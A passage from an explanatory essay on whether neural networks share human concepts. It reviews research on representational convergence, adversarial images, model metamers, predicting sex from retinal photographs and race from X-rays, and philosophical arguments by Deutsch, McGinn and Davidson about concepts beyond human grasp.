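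They also checked whether the upward trend had continued in newer language models. It had partly continued when they measured ability with the kinds of tests that Huh and colleagues used, such as predicting text. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing the average score for every model.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently, though one of their own results fits this less well. Using ImageNet photographs with long captions, they compared how networks ranked the similarity of images. Within one category, vision and language networks agreed 77% to 85% as much as vision networks agreed with each other. When all images were ranked at once, they agreed only 51% to 58% as much. So the disagreement isn't confined to fine distinctions within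 a category.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two questions. The local measure used by Gröger and colleagues compared which items were neighbours, while their global measures used the sizes of similarities. You, Jang and colleagues therefore built a global measure that ignores size. For each network, they connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links that two networks had in common. The agreement remained after the correction and generally rose with the networks' ability. When they also required the distances to match, the trend weakened and eventually flattened.

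This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. At most two items can share such a link, so at least half the links join an item to its nearest neighbour. The strictest test of distance is also extreme, because it gives almost no credit when two distances differ by 1%.

Most of the conflict between these studies therefore comes from the measures. Networks for pictures and text agree well above chance about which things roughly belong together, but much less about exact distances or the closest match among millions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between networks' ability and their similarity appears only with the shared-neighbour measure. Huh and colleagues chose that measure partly because they saw little point in measuring exactly how similar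 unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs both when an animal sees a horse and when it sees a cow in the dark, correlations alone don't settle whether the state means "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations are often similar but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations couldn't converge on the probabilities of events, because those probabilities are not themselves a representation.

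### Networks can agree on something people don't see

Agreement among networks is evidence about people only if whatever makes the networks agree also affects people. Suppose the growers who see only in grey build ten networks with colour cameras. All ten learn the rule "ripe if red", but their agreement does not help the growers see the difference.

Many of the causes of similarity between networks don't apply to people. Most large networks learn from the same internet, have similar designs and run on similar chips. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers' shared preferences may also be part of the explanation. They expect specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, to find their own shortcuts. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks of different designs can share non-robust features that people overlook.

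For colour, the agreement does seem to include people. Huh and colleagues arranged 20 colours by how similarly language models trained only on text represented the words for them. They made a second arrangement based on how often colours occurred within a few pixels of each other in photographs. Both looked roughly like the standard map of how people perceive colours. But people who see colour wrote the text, so the language models could have picked up human perception from it.

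### Guessing a network's mistakes

Experiments on people give more direct evidence. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess what a network had called each one. Some were nonsense patterns that a network had labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel", and others were ordinary pictures with small but visible alterations. Each experiment had 200 participants, except the last, which had 400.

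They reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often the average participant matched it:

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsense patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
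| Nonsense patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same, but asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The share of participants who scored above chance and the average rate of agreement are both correct, but only the average measures how well people can predict a network. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched the network twice counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants would have counted as above chance if they had all guessed at random. Of the 335 people who did the two tasks with 48 labels, none matched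 the network on as many as half the images.

How often people agree with the network also depends on the wrong answers they are offered. The network classified one nonsense pattern, which contained a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. Most people can rule out "bagel", but Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. With alternatives like these, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time over ten images, where chance was 25%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. People seem to notice some of what the network uses, such as the colour and the curve, but they could not reliably pick its answer from four labels like these, even though the network had chosen it from 1,000 with over 99% confidence.

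Next, Dujmović and colleagues picked 20 patterns to which ten networks tended to give the same label. Two networks chosen at random agreed more than 90% of the time. With the difficult alternatives, a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time, and people agreed with one another more often than that. This is the clearest evidence that networks can converge on something other than what people see, although the researchers had picked the alternatives to be tempting.

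Why people fail also matters. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but suggested that the cause might be the limits of human eyesight rather than the concepts people use. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also make mistakes when someone changes an object's colour or pose, which people see perfectly well. In those cases the network is using a feature that people can see but ignore when they name things.

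In the experiment with coloured static, participants did better on later trials than on earlier ones, so practice might help. But all eight images stayed on the screen while the labels changed, so people could have improved by ruling out images they had already chosen. When Dujmović and colleagues made their own static images, participants did no better than chance on any of them.

### Small alterations can sway people

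People can also respond to a feature without being able to name it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds. When they altered a picture of a cat to make networks answer "dog", people were slightly more likely to answer "dog" too. As Dujmović and colleagues note, people's accuracy fell by less than 10%, while the networks gave wrong answers with high confidence. Zhou and Firestone also point out that, to help the alterations work on people, Elsayed and colleagues built a model of the human retina into the method that produced them.

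In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two copies of a picture, each altered towards a different label, and asked a question such as which looked more like a cat. Participants, who had no time limit, picked the copy altered towards "cat" a little more often than chance, even when the alterations were very faint.

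These results don't contradict the failures with static and nonsense patterns, because a forced choice between two pictures, repeated over many people, can detect an influence far too weak to let anyone recognise an object. The results show that people are at least slightly sensitive to some features that sway networks, but not that people rely on those features or could describe them.

### Images that a network can't tell apart

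Another test is based on what a system ignores. A screen can mix red and green light to make a yellow that people can't distinguish from light of a single yellow wavelength. Such pairs, called metamers, show which differences the eye discards.

Feather and colleagues made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image did, so the network's later layers also responded to the two images in almost the same way. They then asked people to sort the new images into 16 categories. People could often recognise images matched at early layers, but many of those matched at late layers looked like meaningless texture. Feather and colleagues found the same problem with networks that recognise sounds.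 Changes to training, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't remove the difference between networks and people.

Other networks often failed to recognise these images too, and they failed largely on the same images that people found hard. So much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. This is hard to reconcile with convergence on a single representation, but it doesn't contradict the shared-neighbour scores, because Huh and colleagues compared networks on photographs and captions. Two networks can arrange those similarly while treating very different sets of strange images as equivalent.

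### Choosing the odd one out

A single similarity score doesn't explain why two systems differ. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner and colleagues looked for the properties behind people's and a network's judgments. In their task, people see three objects and pick the odd one out. Given a fire engine, a tomato and a bus, someone judging by use will pick the tomato, while someone judging by colour may pick the bus. The researchers worked out the network's choices from how similar its internal activity was for different objects. They then found a small set of dimensions that could account for people's choices, and another for the network's.

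The network relied much more on visual properties, such as texture and shape, while people relied more on what things are. Both kinds of property are familiar to people, and the difference was mostly in how much weight each received. Some of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name at first, but comparing them directly with the human dimensions revealed differences that the names had hidden.

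Training can reduce this difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that vision networks poorly represented broad human categories, such as "animal", which includes both dogs and fish. They trained one network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices and used it to adjust others. The adjusted networks matched human judgments better and performed better on unfamiliar data. The need for this extra training suggests that good learners do not all arrive at human categories on their own.

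Koepke and colleagues, by contrast, found that the similarity between vision and language networks lay in broad categories. The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. A vision network can match a language model in grouping two photographs as dogs, and still differ from people in how similar it treats dogs and fish as being.

### Do better networks become more like people?

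Hewitt and colleagues argue that the differences between networks and people will probably grow, even though larger models have come to share more and more human abilities. The gap could appear to shrink as machines approached human performance, but machines that surpass it will, by definition, have abilities that people lack. Hewitt and colleagues also expect adversarial examples to persist, along with cases in which one meaningless word in a prompt completely changes a model's answer.

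In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared the vision of neural networks with that of humans and other primates on three benchmarks. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also resembled primates more closely. As accuracy reached and passed the human level, the resemblance stopped growing, and on some measures it fell. The researchers suggest that the newer networks use visual strategies that primates don't.

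This doesn't conflict with Huh and colleagues' finding that better networks resemble one another more, because networks could become more like one another and less like people. As they converged on better ways to predict, they would resemble human vision only while it was among the best solutions available.

But superhuman ability doesn't prove that a network uses features people can't understand. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, yet an engineer can fully explain how it works. A machine can outperform people by using familiar features more consistently, combining more of them, or searching further ahead. Only some superhuman skill requires new features, and people may be able to learn those, as the chess grandmasters perhaps did with AlphaZero's. Linsley and colleagues' benchmarks measure whether networks see as primates do, not whether people can understand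 how networks see.

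## What happened when unexplained features were investigated in science and medicine

Researchers have tried to find out what some networks detect that people don't see, and they have pursued this furthest with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease. The networks could also tell from a photograph whether the patient was a man or a woman, which eye specialists cannot do.

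The network had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, which means that for a randomly chosen man and woman, it rates the man's photograph as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The score was the same for 12,026 patients in Britain and 999 in the United States, though the training photographs came from the same two sources.

Poplin and colleagues then made heat maps of the parts of the photographs that mattered most. For sex, these mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve and the main blood vessels enter the eye. The maps show only location, and they came from separate, smaller networks, so they don't strictly describe the networks that scored 0.97.

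### Mascara, chromosomes and blood vessels

Eye specialists proposed many explanations, including the distance between the optic disc and the fovea (the small pit that gives the sharpest vision), the layout of the blood vessels, and traces of mascara. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) tested some of these ideas using a network they had trained, which classified 82.9% of single photographs correctly (*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*).

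One hypothesis was that the network identified women by a patchy pattern of light-sensitive cells in the retina. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might produce such a pattern. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they can't have the pattern, and a network that relied on it should have classified them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis.

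They then covered one small part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded how the network's answer changed. The area around the optic disc mattered in 80% of 120 photographs, and the centre of the macula, the region around the fovea, mattered in about half. The researchers marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these features overlapped too much between men and women to be much help. Finally, after looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, they noticed that the angles between certain blood vessels differed between the sexes.

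This difference was real but weak. Dieck and colleagues taught it to 210 people in an online quiz with 50 practice photographs, and the participants scored an average of 54% on 50 new ones. The researchers concluded that the network must also use features that are "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

### Fourteen hypotheses

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues treated a network's heat maps as a source of guesses rather than explanations. They also altered photographs to make the network more confident that an eye was male or female. Photographs altered towards male gained thick, tube-like shapes resembling blood vessels and had more prominent optic discs.

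The researchers used these pictures to write down 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "male eyes have more vessel branches". They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine passed. They then tested those nine on another 400, and five passed again. The vessels in male eyes had more branches, more nodes (roughly, the points where vessels meet or end) and a greater total length, and they covered more of one quarter of the retina. The ring around the optic disc was also darker in male eyes.

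Then 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs took a lesson of about 15 minutes, which described the differences and gave 50 practice pairs, each with one male and one female eye. Before the lesson, both groups picked the male eye about 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Afterwards, both scored about 66%, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sorting day-old chicks by sex. Professionals take years to master that skill, but novices soon matched them once researchers had identified a simple cue and explained it.

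This is good evidence that people can learn to see something they had always missed. It is weaker evidence that the five differences taught them to see it, because nobody took the practice test with feedback but without the descriptions. It also doesn't show that the network uses the five differences, since the researchers never changed one of them in a photograph to see whether the network's answer changed. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the same five differences with the same effect sizes, but its hypotheses came from a network with a different design.

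Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) connected features more closely to a classifier's answers in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They used the classifier to guide the training of a second network, which learned to generate realistic medical images and to represent whatever affected the classifier's output. They then increased or decreased one property of an image at a time and kept the properties that most often changed the classifier's prediction. A panel that included doctors and social scientists looked at the altered images and suggested what each property was.

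Using this method, Lang and colleagues found previously unknown differences between male and female retinas. They also found that a network predicting low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye responded to eye make-up, presumably because women are more likely both to wear it and to be anaemic. They present their results as hypotheses for later research, since a classifier can respond to a property that has nothing to do with the body.

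### How much of the retinal signal is left?

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, started from 42 measurements that eye doctors already knew how to make, including vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc, and the amounts of red, green and blue at nine places. A simple weighted formula of these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.80 on 1,653 healthy eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima. The group's studies found that women tend to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea, and a greener colour around the disc. In children, the formula's score rose from 56.3% at an average age of 8.5 to 73.1% at 11.5, so some of the differences may develop around puberty.

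The table compares these results with two others. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that doctors built without writing code. In *The German National Cohort*, Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on new photographs from 45,247 people. Judging a pair is easier than judging a single photograph, so the two columns are not comparable.

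| Judge | Male eye picked from a pair | Single photographs right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poplin and colleagues' networks | 97% | – |
| The network built without code | 93% | 86.5% |
| Roa and colleagues' best network | 92% | 84% |
| Dieck and colleagues' network | – | 83% |
| Yamashita and colleagues' 42 measurements | 80% | – |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 66% or 73%, depending on the test set | – |
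| Ophthalmologists after the 15-minute lesson | 66% | – |
| People after the online quiz's lesson | – | 54% |

The participants trained by Delavari and colleagues did about as well as the network that inspired the lesson, but that network was weak. It learned from a few thousand photographs, while Poplin and colleagues' network learned from about 1.8 million. The result therefore doesn't show whether people could learn whatever lets a network score 97% rather than 73%.

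The sizes of the five differences suggest how much they leave unexplained. Male eyes had 349 nodes on average and female eyes 333, a difference of about 0.3 of the typical variation among people of the same sex, which was about 56 nodes. Given one male and one female eye, someone who always guessed that the eye with more nodes was male would be right about 58% of the time. If all five measurements were independent and followed bell curves, the best way of combining them would raise this to about 65%. The real figure is probably lower, because at least three of the five describe the same web of vessels.

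To reach 97% on the same assumptions, a network would need a single difference of about 2.7 times the normal variation, or more than a hundred independent differences that are each a quarter of the normal variation. Specialists would probably have noticed a single difference that large if it were visible in familiar terms, so it would have to be something they have no concept for. A hundred small differences could all be ordinary, such as slightly wider angles and darker patches, and people would still be unable to hold the rule in mind. We can't tell from the score alone which of these is closer to the truth, and a network could also use a mixture.

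Researchers could test whether the 42 measurements cover the network's cues by pairing each man with a woman who has nearly the same measurements. The network's score on these pairs would fall to about 50% if the measurements covered its cues, and stay near 97% if it were using something else. None of these studies ran this test. Yamashita and colleagues still describe the network's features as elusive, nine years after the original result.

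Even the known differences may not hold everywhere. Roa and colleagues used software to measure the optic disc and vessels in about 28,000 of their participants and found only small differences between the sexes, with slightly denser vessels in women. Delavari and colleagues found more extensive vessels in men. The two groups measured different parts of the retina in different ways, so both could be right, but a doctor who had learned that more vessels indicate a man would have reason to doubt that rule.

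The studies also differ on which parts of the eye to examine. The network built without code correctly classified 85.4% of healthy eyes from another hospital but only 69.4% of those with a diseased fovea, which suggests that it relied on the fovea. Delavari and colleagues proposed hypotheses mainly about the disc and vessels, because those stood out in their pictures.

Identifying someone's sex from a retina has little medical use, but the same approach may help with disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* applied it to eyes damaged by diabetes. A network identified sex from these eyes at least as well as earlier networks had with similarly small sets of photographs. This tentatively suggests that the disease may look different in men and women.

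### Race in X-rays

Networks can also predict a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reports that this worked for several kinds of scan and on images from other collections. The researchers tried to explain it by checking whether obvious differences between groups of patients were enough:

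| Information available | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays of people with similar body-mass index | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Breast tissue density alone | 0.54 |
| Age and breast tissue density | 0.61 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |

The second row is the most informative, because a network that worked out race from body size should have done badly when everyone was about the same size. The other rows show that a single clue isn't enough, but they don't rule out a combination of many. Under the assumptions used for the retina, about 50 independent clues, each as weak as body-mass index, would together reach the 0.81 reported for mammograms. The diagnoses recorded for each patient also predicted race much less well than the X-rays did.

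The signal may come from outside the patient's body. Recorded race is a social category that can correlate with where people live, which hospital they attend and how staff take their X-rays. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes networks that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned to recognise the hospital an image came from. Networks can use differences in how hospitals take and process images as shortcuts. Lang and colleagues found that underexposure in chest X-rays also made a network more likely to predict an abnormality.

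The networks also predicted race from images taken elsewhere, so a quirk of one hospital can't explain the results, though a practice that many hospitals share could. For example, if hospitals that serve poorer areas tend to have older machines, and race and poverty are correlated in the same way in many cities, a network could predict race from the machine in all of them. To test this, researchers could compare patients whose images came from the same machine with the same settings. If the networks predicted race less accurately within these groups, the signal would be partly an artefact in Buckner's sense, and an engineer could explain that part without discovering anything about anatomy.

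A network that can detect race from an X-ray might use race when making a diagnosis, and a doctor looking at the same image would have no way to notice. People can measure whether the network makes more mistakes for one group without knowing which cue reveals race, but they need to know the cue to remove it safely. If it comes from the exposure settings, they can standardise the images, but if it comes from anatomy, removing it might also remove information needed for the diagnosis.

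### Patterns spread along a protein

Buckner's main example of a feature that people might never grasp came from protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the forces between the amino acids are so complicated that philosophers long cited folding as something nobody could work out from the parts. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold first entered a regular competition for predicting protein shapes in 2018, and Buckner reports that it was about 15% more accurate than groups of expert scientists. Later versions were far better and became routine tools in biology.

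Buckner speculated, for the sake of argument, that success of this kind might depend on "interaction fingerprints" distributed along the whole chain, and compared them to the non-robust features of image classifiers. The fingerprint research he cited was about how the surfaces of already folded proteins interact with other molecules, so it is not evidence about how AlphaFold predicts folding.

A pattern that is scattered along a protein chain may be simple in three dimensions. The 12th and 87th amino acids are far apart in the sequence, but they may touch when the protein folds. Someone who can see the folded shape may be able to replace a long list of positions with "this patch is positively charged".

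AlphaFold uses one long-distance signal of this kind that biologists understood before it was built. Suppose the 12th amino acid in a protein has a positive charge, the 87th has a negative one, and their attraction holds the protein together. A mutation that reverses one charge will do harm unless another mutation reverses the other. Now suppose that among 100 related proteins from different species, each position is positive in half and negative in the other half. If the two positions were unrelated, they would have opposite charges in about 50 of the proteins. If they have opposite charges in 90, they probably touch. This pattern can't be seen in a single protein, but it is easy to understand.

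Knowing about this signal doesn't explain how a network combines thousands of such hints into a shape. Researchers have begun using sparse autoencoders to examine networks trained on protein sequences. Some of the features they found match parts of proteins that biologists had already catalogued, such as the places where other molecules bind. This supports the view that networks and people share many concepts, but the comparison can identify only features that are already in the catalogue. A feature with no match might represent unknown biology, a mixture of familiar things, or an artifact of the autoencoder.

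### A signal without a theory

*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) uses the term "semantic opacity" for a problem with models that look for patterns in unlabeled data. It occurs when scientists can translate a model's output into scientific concepts only by relying on theories about the subject they were using the model to learn about.

Suppose biologists know of ten cell types in a tissue, and a model sorts pictures of the cells into eleven groups. The extra group could be a new type, a stage in the life of a known type, or cells damaged during sample preparation. To decide, the biologists need a theory of which differences define a cell type, but they had hoped to get that theory from the model. This problem is most likely to arise in exploratory research, where there is little theory to guide experiments.

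According to the same paper, the usual tools for explaining networks are poorly suited to this problem. A heat map might show that the model puts cells in the eleventh group because of a dark spot near the edge. The biologists would then know what the model had detected, but not what the spot was. This is harder to resolve than Sullivan's link uncertainty, because the biologists may not know which evidence to collect.

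The retina studies had an advantage because researchers could check every proposed difference against hospitals' independent records of each patient's sex. But a similar difficulty arose when Yamashita and colleagues used their formula for a new purpose, comparing people with and without certain conditions. The formula scores each eye from 0 (more like a typical man's) to 1 (more like a typical woman's). Women with high blood pressure scored 0.68 on average, and other women 0.63. For diabetes, the averages were 0.74 and 0.64.

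If a high score reflects female hormones, this result is the opposite of what the researchers expected, because those hormones seem to protect against both conditions. They then divided the women at age 50, the average age of menopause in Japan, and found the differences only in the older group. They suggest that women with high hormone levels before menopause may have avoided these conditions until the protection ended. This explanation could be true, but it assumes that the score reflects hormones, which no study has tested directly. When the researchers analysed sex, age, smoking and both conditions together, only sex had a significant relationship with the score. The formula is completely readable, so the difficulty isn't in understanding the calculation.

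An experiment can sometimes make up for the lack of a theory. The biologists could keep cells from the eleventh group alive and watch whether they turned into one of the ten known types. If they did, the group would be a stage in that type's development. Researchers can't watch an adult's retina change sex, but they could follow children through puberty and see which retinal features changed along with their hormones.

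### Successes are easier to publish

Published cases probably make unexplained features look easier to understand than they are. A team that finds out what a network detected has a discovery to report, while a team whose guesses all fail may have nothing a journal would accept. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose 100 teams try and 20 succeed. If 16 of the successful teams publish and only 8 of the other 80 do, a reader will find 24 papers, two thirds of them reporting success, even though only a fifth of the attempts succeeded.

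Selection can also exaggerate results within a single study. In Delavari and colleagues' first round of testing, on 100 photographs, the difference in the number of nodes was 0.98 of the normal variation, but in the second round, on another 400, it was 0.30. The difference in vessel coverage of the whole retina fell from 0.59 to almost zero. A team that had stopped after the first round would have reported nine differences, several of them greatly overestimated and some probably false.

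There is also a bias in the other direction, because cases tend to become famous when they baffle people. When researchers quickly find that a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, nobody counts it as an investigation of a mysterious feature. The retina and X-ray cases attracted attention because the obvious explanations had failed, so they are probably harder than average.

Failed searches can also mislead. Dieck and colleagues found no difference in colour between male and female retinas, but Yamashita and colleagues found one around the optic disc, and Delavari and colleagues found a difference in brightness there. Dieck and colleagues had adjusted all their photographs to bring out the blood vessels, which they believe removed most of the differences in colour. So at least one feature they couldn't find was an ordinary one that they had hidden when they prepared the images.

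## Could a concept be beyond human grasp in principle?

A feature is alien if people could never grasp it. A failed search like the one by Dieck and colleagues can't show that a feature is alien, because a later search might succeed. Teaching the feature to someone would show that it isn't alien, but no experiment so far can show that a feature is. The arguments for and against alien concepts therefore come mostly from philosophy, and depend on what minds, computers and languages are.

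### Universal computers and universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that no thinking machine could have thoughts that are closed to people. His argument is roughly this:

- All thinking is a form of computation.
- A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
- The human brain is a universal computer, and technology can give people as much speed and memory as any other thinker has.
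- So people can think anything that any other thinker can.

The second premise is the most secure. In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple machine that can imitate any other machine of its kind by reading that machine's description and following the steps. For the same reason, an old laptop with enough storage could run the largest language model, though it might take days to produce a word.

This is the gap Creel pointed out between carrying out a computation and understanding it. Someone could work through the modular addition network with a pencil and never notice that it was using dials. At ten seconds a multiplication, each answer would take over three weeks.

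In an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter says that in kindergarten he could have learned to carry out every step of a piece of formal logic with no idea why he was doing it. If he had forgotten a step, he couldn't have worked it out again. Any understanding, if there was any, would have belonged to him and the instructions together.

Deutsch can reply that the extra hardware could become part of the person. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why machines won't be able to understand more than people. Deutsch answered that if somebody lacked the part of the brain needed for mathematical insight, or for love, a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would work just as well. He also guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect.

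If Deutsch is right, an ape's brain is already powerful enough to run a human mind, yet no ape understands quantum mechanics. This reply therefore implies that a universal brain also needs the right program to understand a concept. Under explanatory optimism, people may use notebooks, computers and good teachers. But if engineers rebuilt someone's brain to hold a new concept, that person's understanding would be poor evidence that people can grasp it.

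Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that the human way of thinking can already reach every explanation. One of his two reasons for it is that all thinkers must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing explanations and criticising them. But two thinkers could share this method and still differ in which guesses they can make.

Deutsch gives his other reason in *The Beginning of Infinity*, replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if more speed and memory wouldn't help, Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which is no better than believing in the supernatural. This doesn't follow, because something can have an explanation even if one species can't understand it. Quantum theory explains a great deal even though chimpanzees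 can't understand it.

Deutsch doesn't regard his view as proved. In another interview, *Deutsch Files III*, he says nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of what it is. His view also applies only to things that have an explanation. The only explanation of a network that has memorised a million coin tosses is that it memorised them, and people still couldn't hold its rule in mind.

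### Minds that are closed to some concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead to a grasp of that property. He reasoned that minds are products of evolution, each good at some things and bad at others. A monkey can't form the concept of an electron. McGinn saw no reason why the human mind should be an exception, so some real properties may be closed to people too.

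Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* similarly argues against Deutsch that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes or protein folding. That is true, but people discovered quantum mechanics even though natural selection didn't shape them to do that either. Evolution gives a reason to expect limits on human understanding but doesn't show where they are.

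McGinn's comparison with monkeys is also weaker than it looks, because monkeys have no writing or mathematics. People use these to build new concepts out of old ones, including concepts of things nobody has ever seen or touched, such as electrons. A species that can do this may face no further barrier, or it may meet another one later, and the comparison with monkeys is consistent with both possibilities.

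McGinn's example of a closed property is whatever connects the brain to consciousness. People can observe only their experiences through introspection and only cells by studying the brain, so he thought that neither method could ever reveal the connection. In contrast, researchers can inspect everything inside an artificial network. Each feature has an exact definition in simple arithmetic, though it may be millions of steps long.

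People have access to a network's features, so if one is closed to them, it must be because they can't get from its long definition to an understanding of what it is. This makes complete closure harder to defend for networks than for consciousness, but it doesn't rule it out, since the definition may be no more helpful than Weinberg's mountain of computer tape.

### Recognising a concept without translating it

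Some philosophers doubt that the idea of an alien set of concepts even makes sense. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, pointed out that people who describe radically foreign ways of thinking always do it in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language couldn't be matched up with English, and then explained in English what Hopi sentences meant. Part of Davidson's argument can be set out like this:

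- If a set of concepts were completely alien, nobody could translate the language that expresses it into ours.
- To recognise some activity as language, we have to attribute detailed beliefs and intentions to the speaker.
- We can't attribute such beliefs and intentions unless we can translate the speaker's words.
- So we could never have good reason to think that we had found a completely alien set of concepts.

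Davidson considers a way round this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. We would then seem to know of a language that can't be translated into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating at all. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated their claim correctly.

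The third premise needs more support, and Davidson admits that the case is obscure until someone explains the link between translating words and attributing beliefs. The conclusion is also about what we could recognise, which isn't the same as what exists. The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in 1986 by imagining a world where everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. These people couldn't understand general relativity. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing was beyond their understanding, he would be wrong. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson gets from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative conceptual schemes" only by using a term in two senses.

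Networks provide a further way to test the third premise, because researchers can study what a network does with a feature without treating the network as a speaker. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property:

- **Information:** the activity correlates with the property.
- **Use:** removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
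- **Misrepresentation:** putting the activity into the network when the property is absent makes the network respond as if it were present.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature without knowing what the feature means. The other two conditions are harder to test, because researchers need a way to tell when the property is present. If they defined the property as "whatever makes this unit active", the unit could never be wrong, and every unit in every network would perfectly represent something.

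An independent measurement can provide evidence that a unit in a network responds to something real, even if nobody can interpret the unit. Suppose a network inspects photographs of leaves, and disabling one such unit lowers its accuracy from 90% to 75%. Among plants that look healthy to the growers, 80% of those that strongly activate the unit wilt within a week, compared with 10% of the rest. The growers have good evidence that the unit responds to something real and that the network uses it, but they still don't know whether it is an infection, a lack of water or something that fits none of their categories.

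So a network's causal use of a feature gives people a way to recognise the feature before they can translate it. Davidson treats partial failures of translation like this one separately, and argues that we can make sense of them only against a background of shared beliefs. Even then, he says, we don't have to conclude that the other party has different concepts rather than different opinions. The growers do rely on a shared background, since they know what leaves and wilting are. But they can also switch the unit off and see what changes, which they can't do with a foreign speaker's words, although this test can't show that the feature will stay untranslated.

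### Meanings unlike ours

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) think that Davidson's method of translation could fail for AI systems. We might see that a system is sorting objects but find that none of our categories match its sorting. The method also starts from a speaker's beliefs and desires, and a system may have neither.

Their own argument begins with what gives words their meaning. For people, this may depend on what speakers intend, on the history of a name, or on a habit of deferring to experts. These are facts about human communities, and they could have been different. AI systems may lack some of these features and have different ones, so their outputs may get meaning in another way, and may even mean things that no human phrase does. For example, the language model GPT-3 learned largely from web pages collected by an archive called Common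 Crawl. Perhaps what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" depends partly on how the archive selects and stores pages. If so, its fluent English sentences might not mean what they would if a person wrote them.

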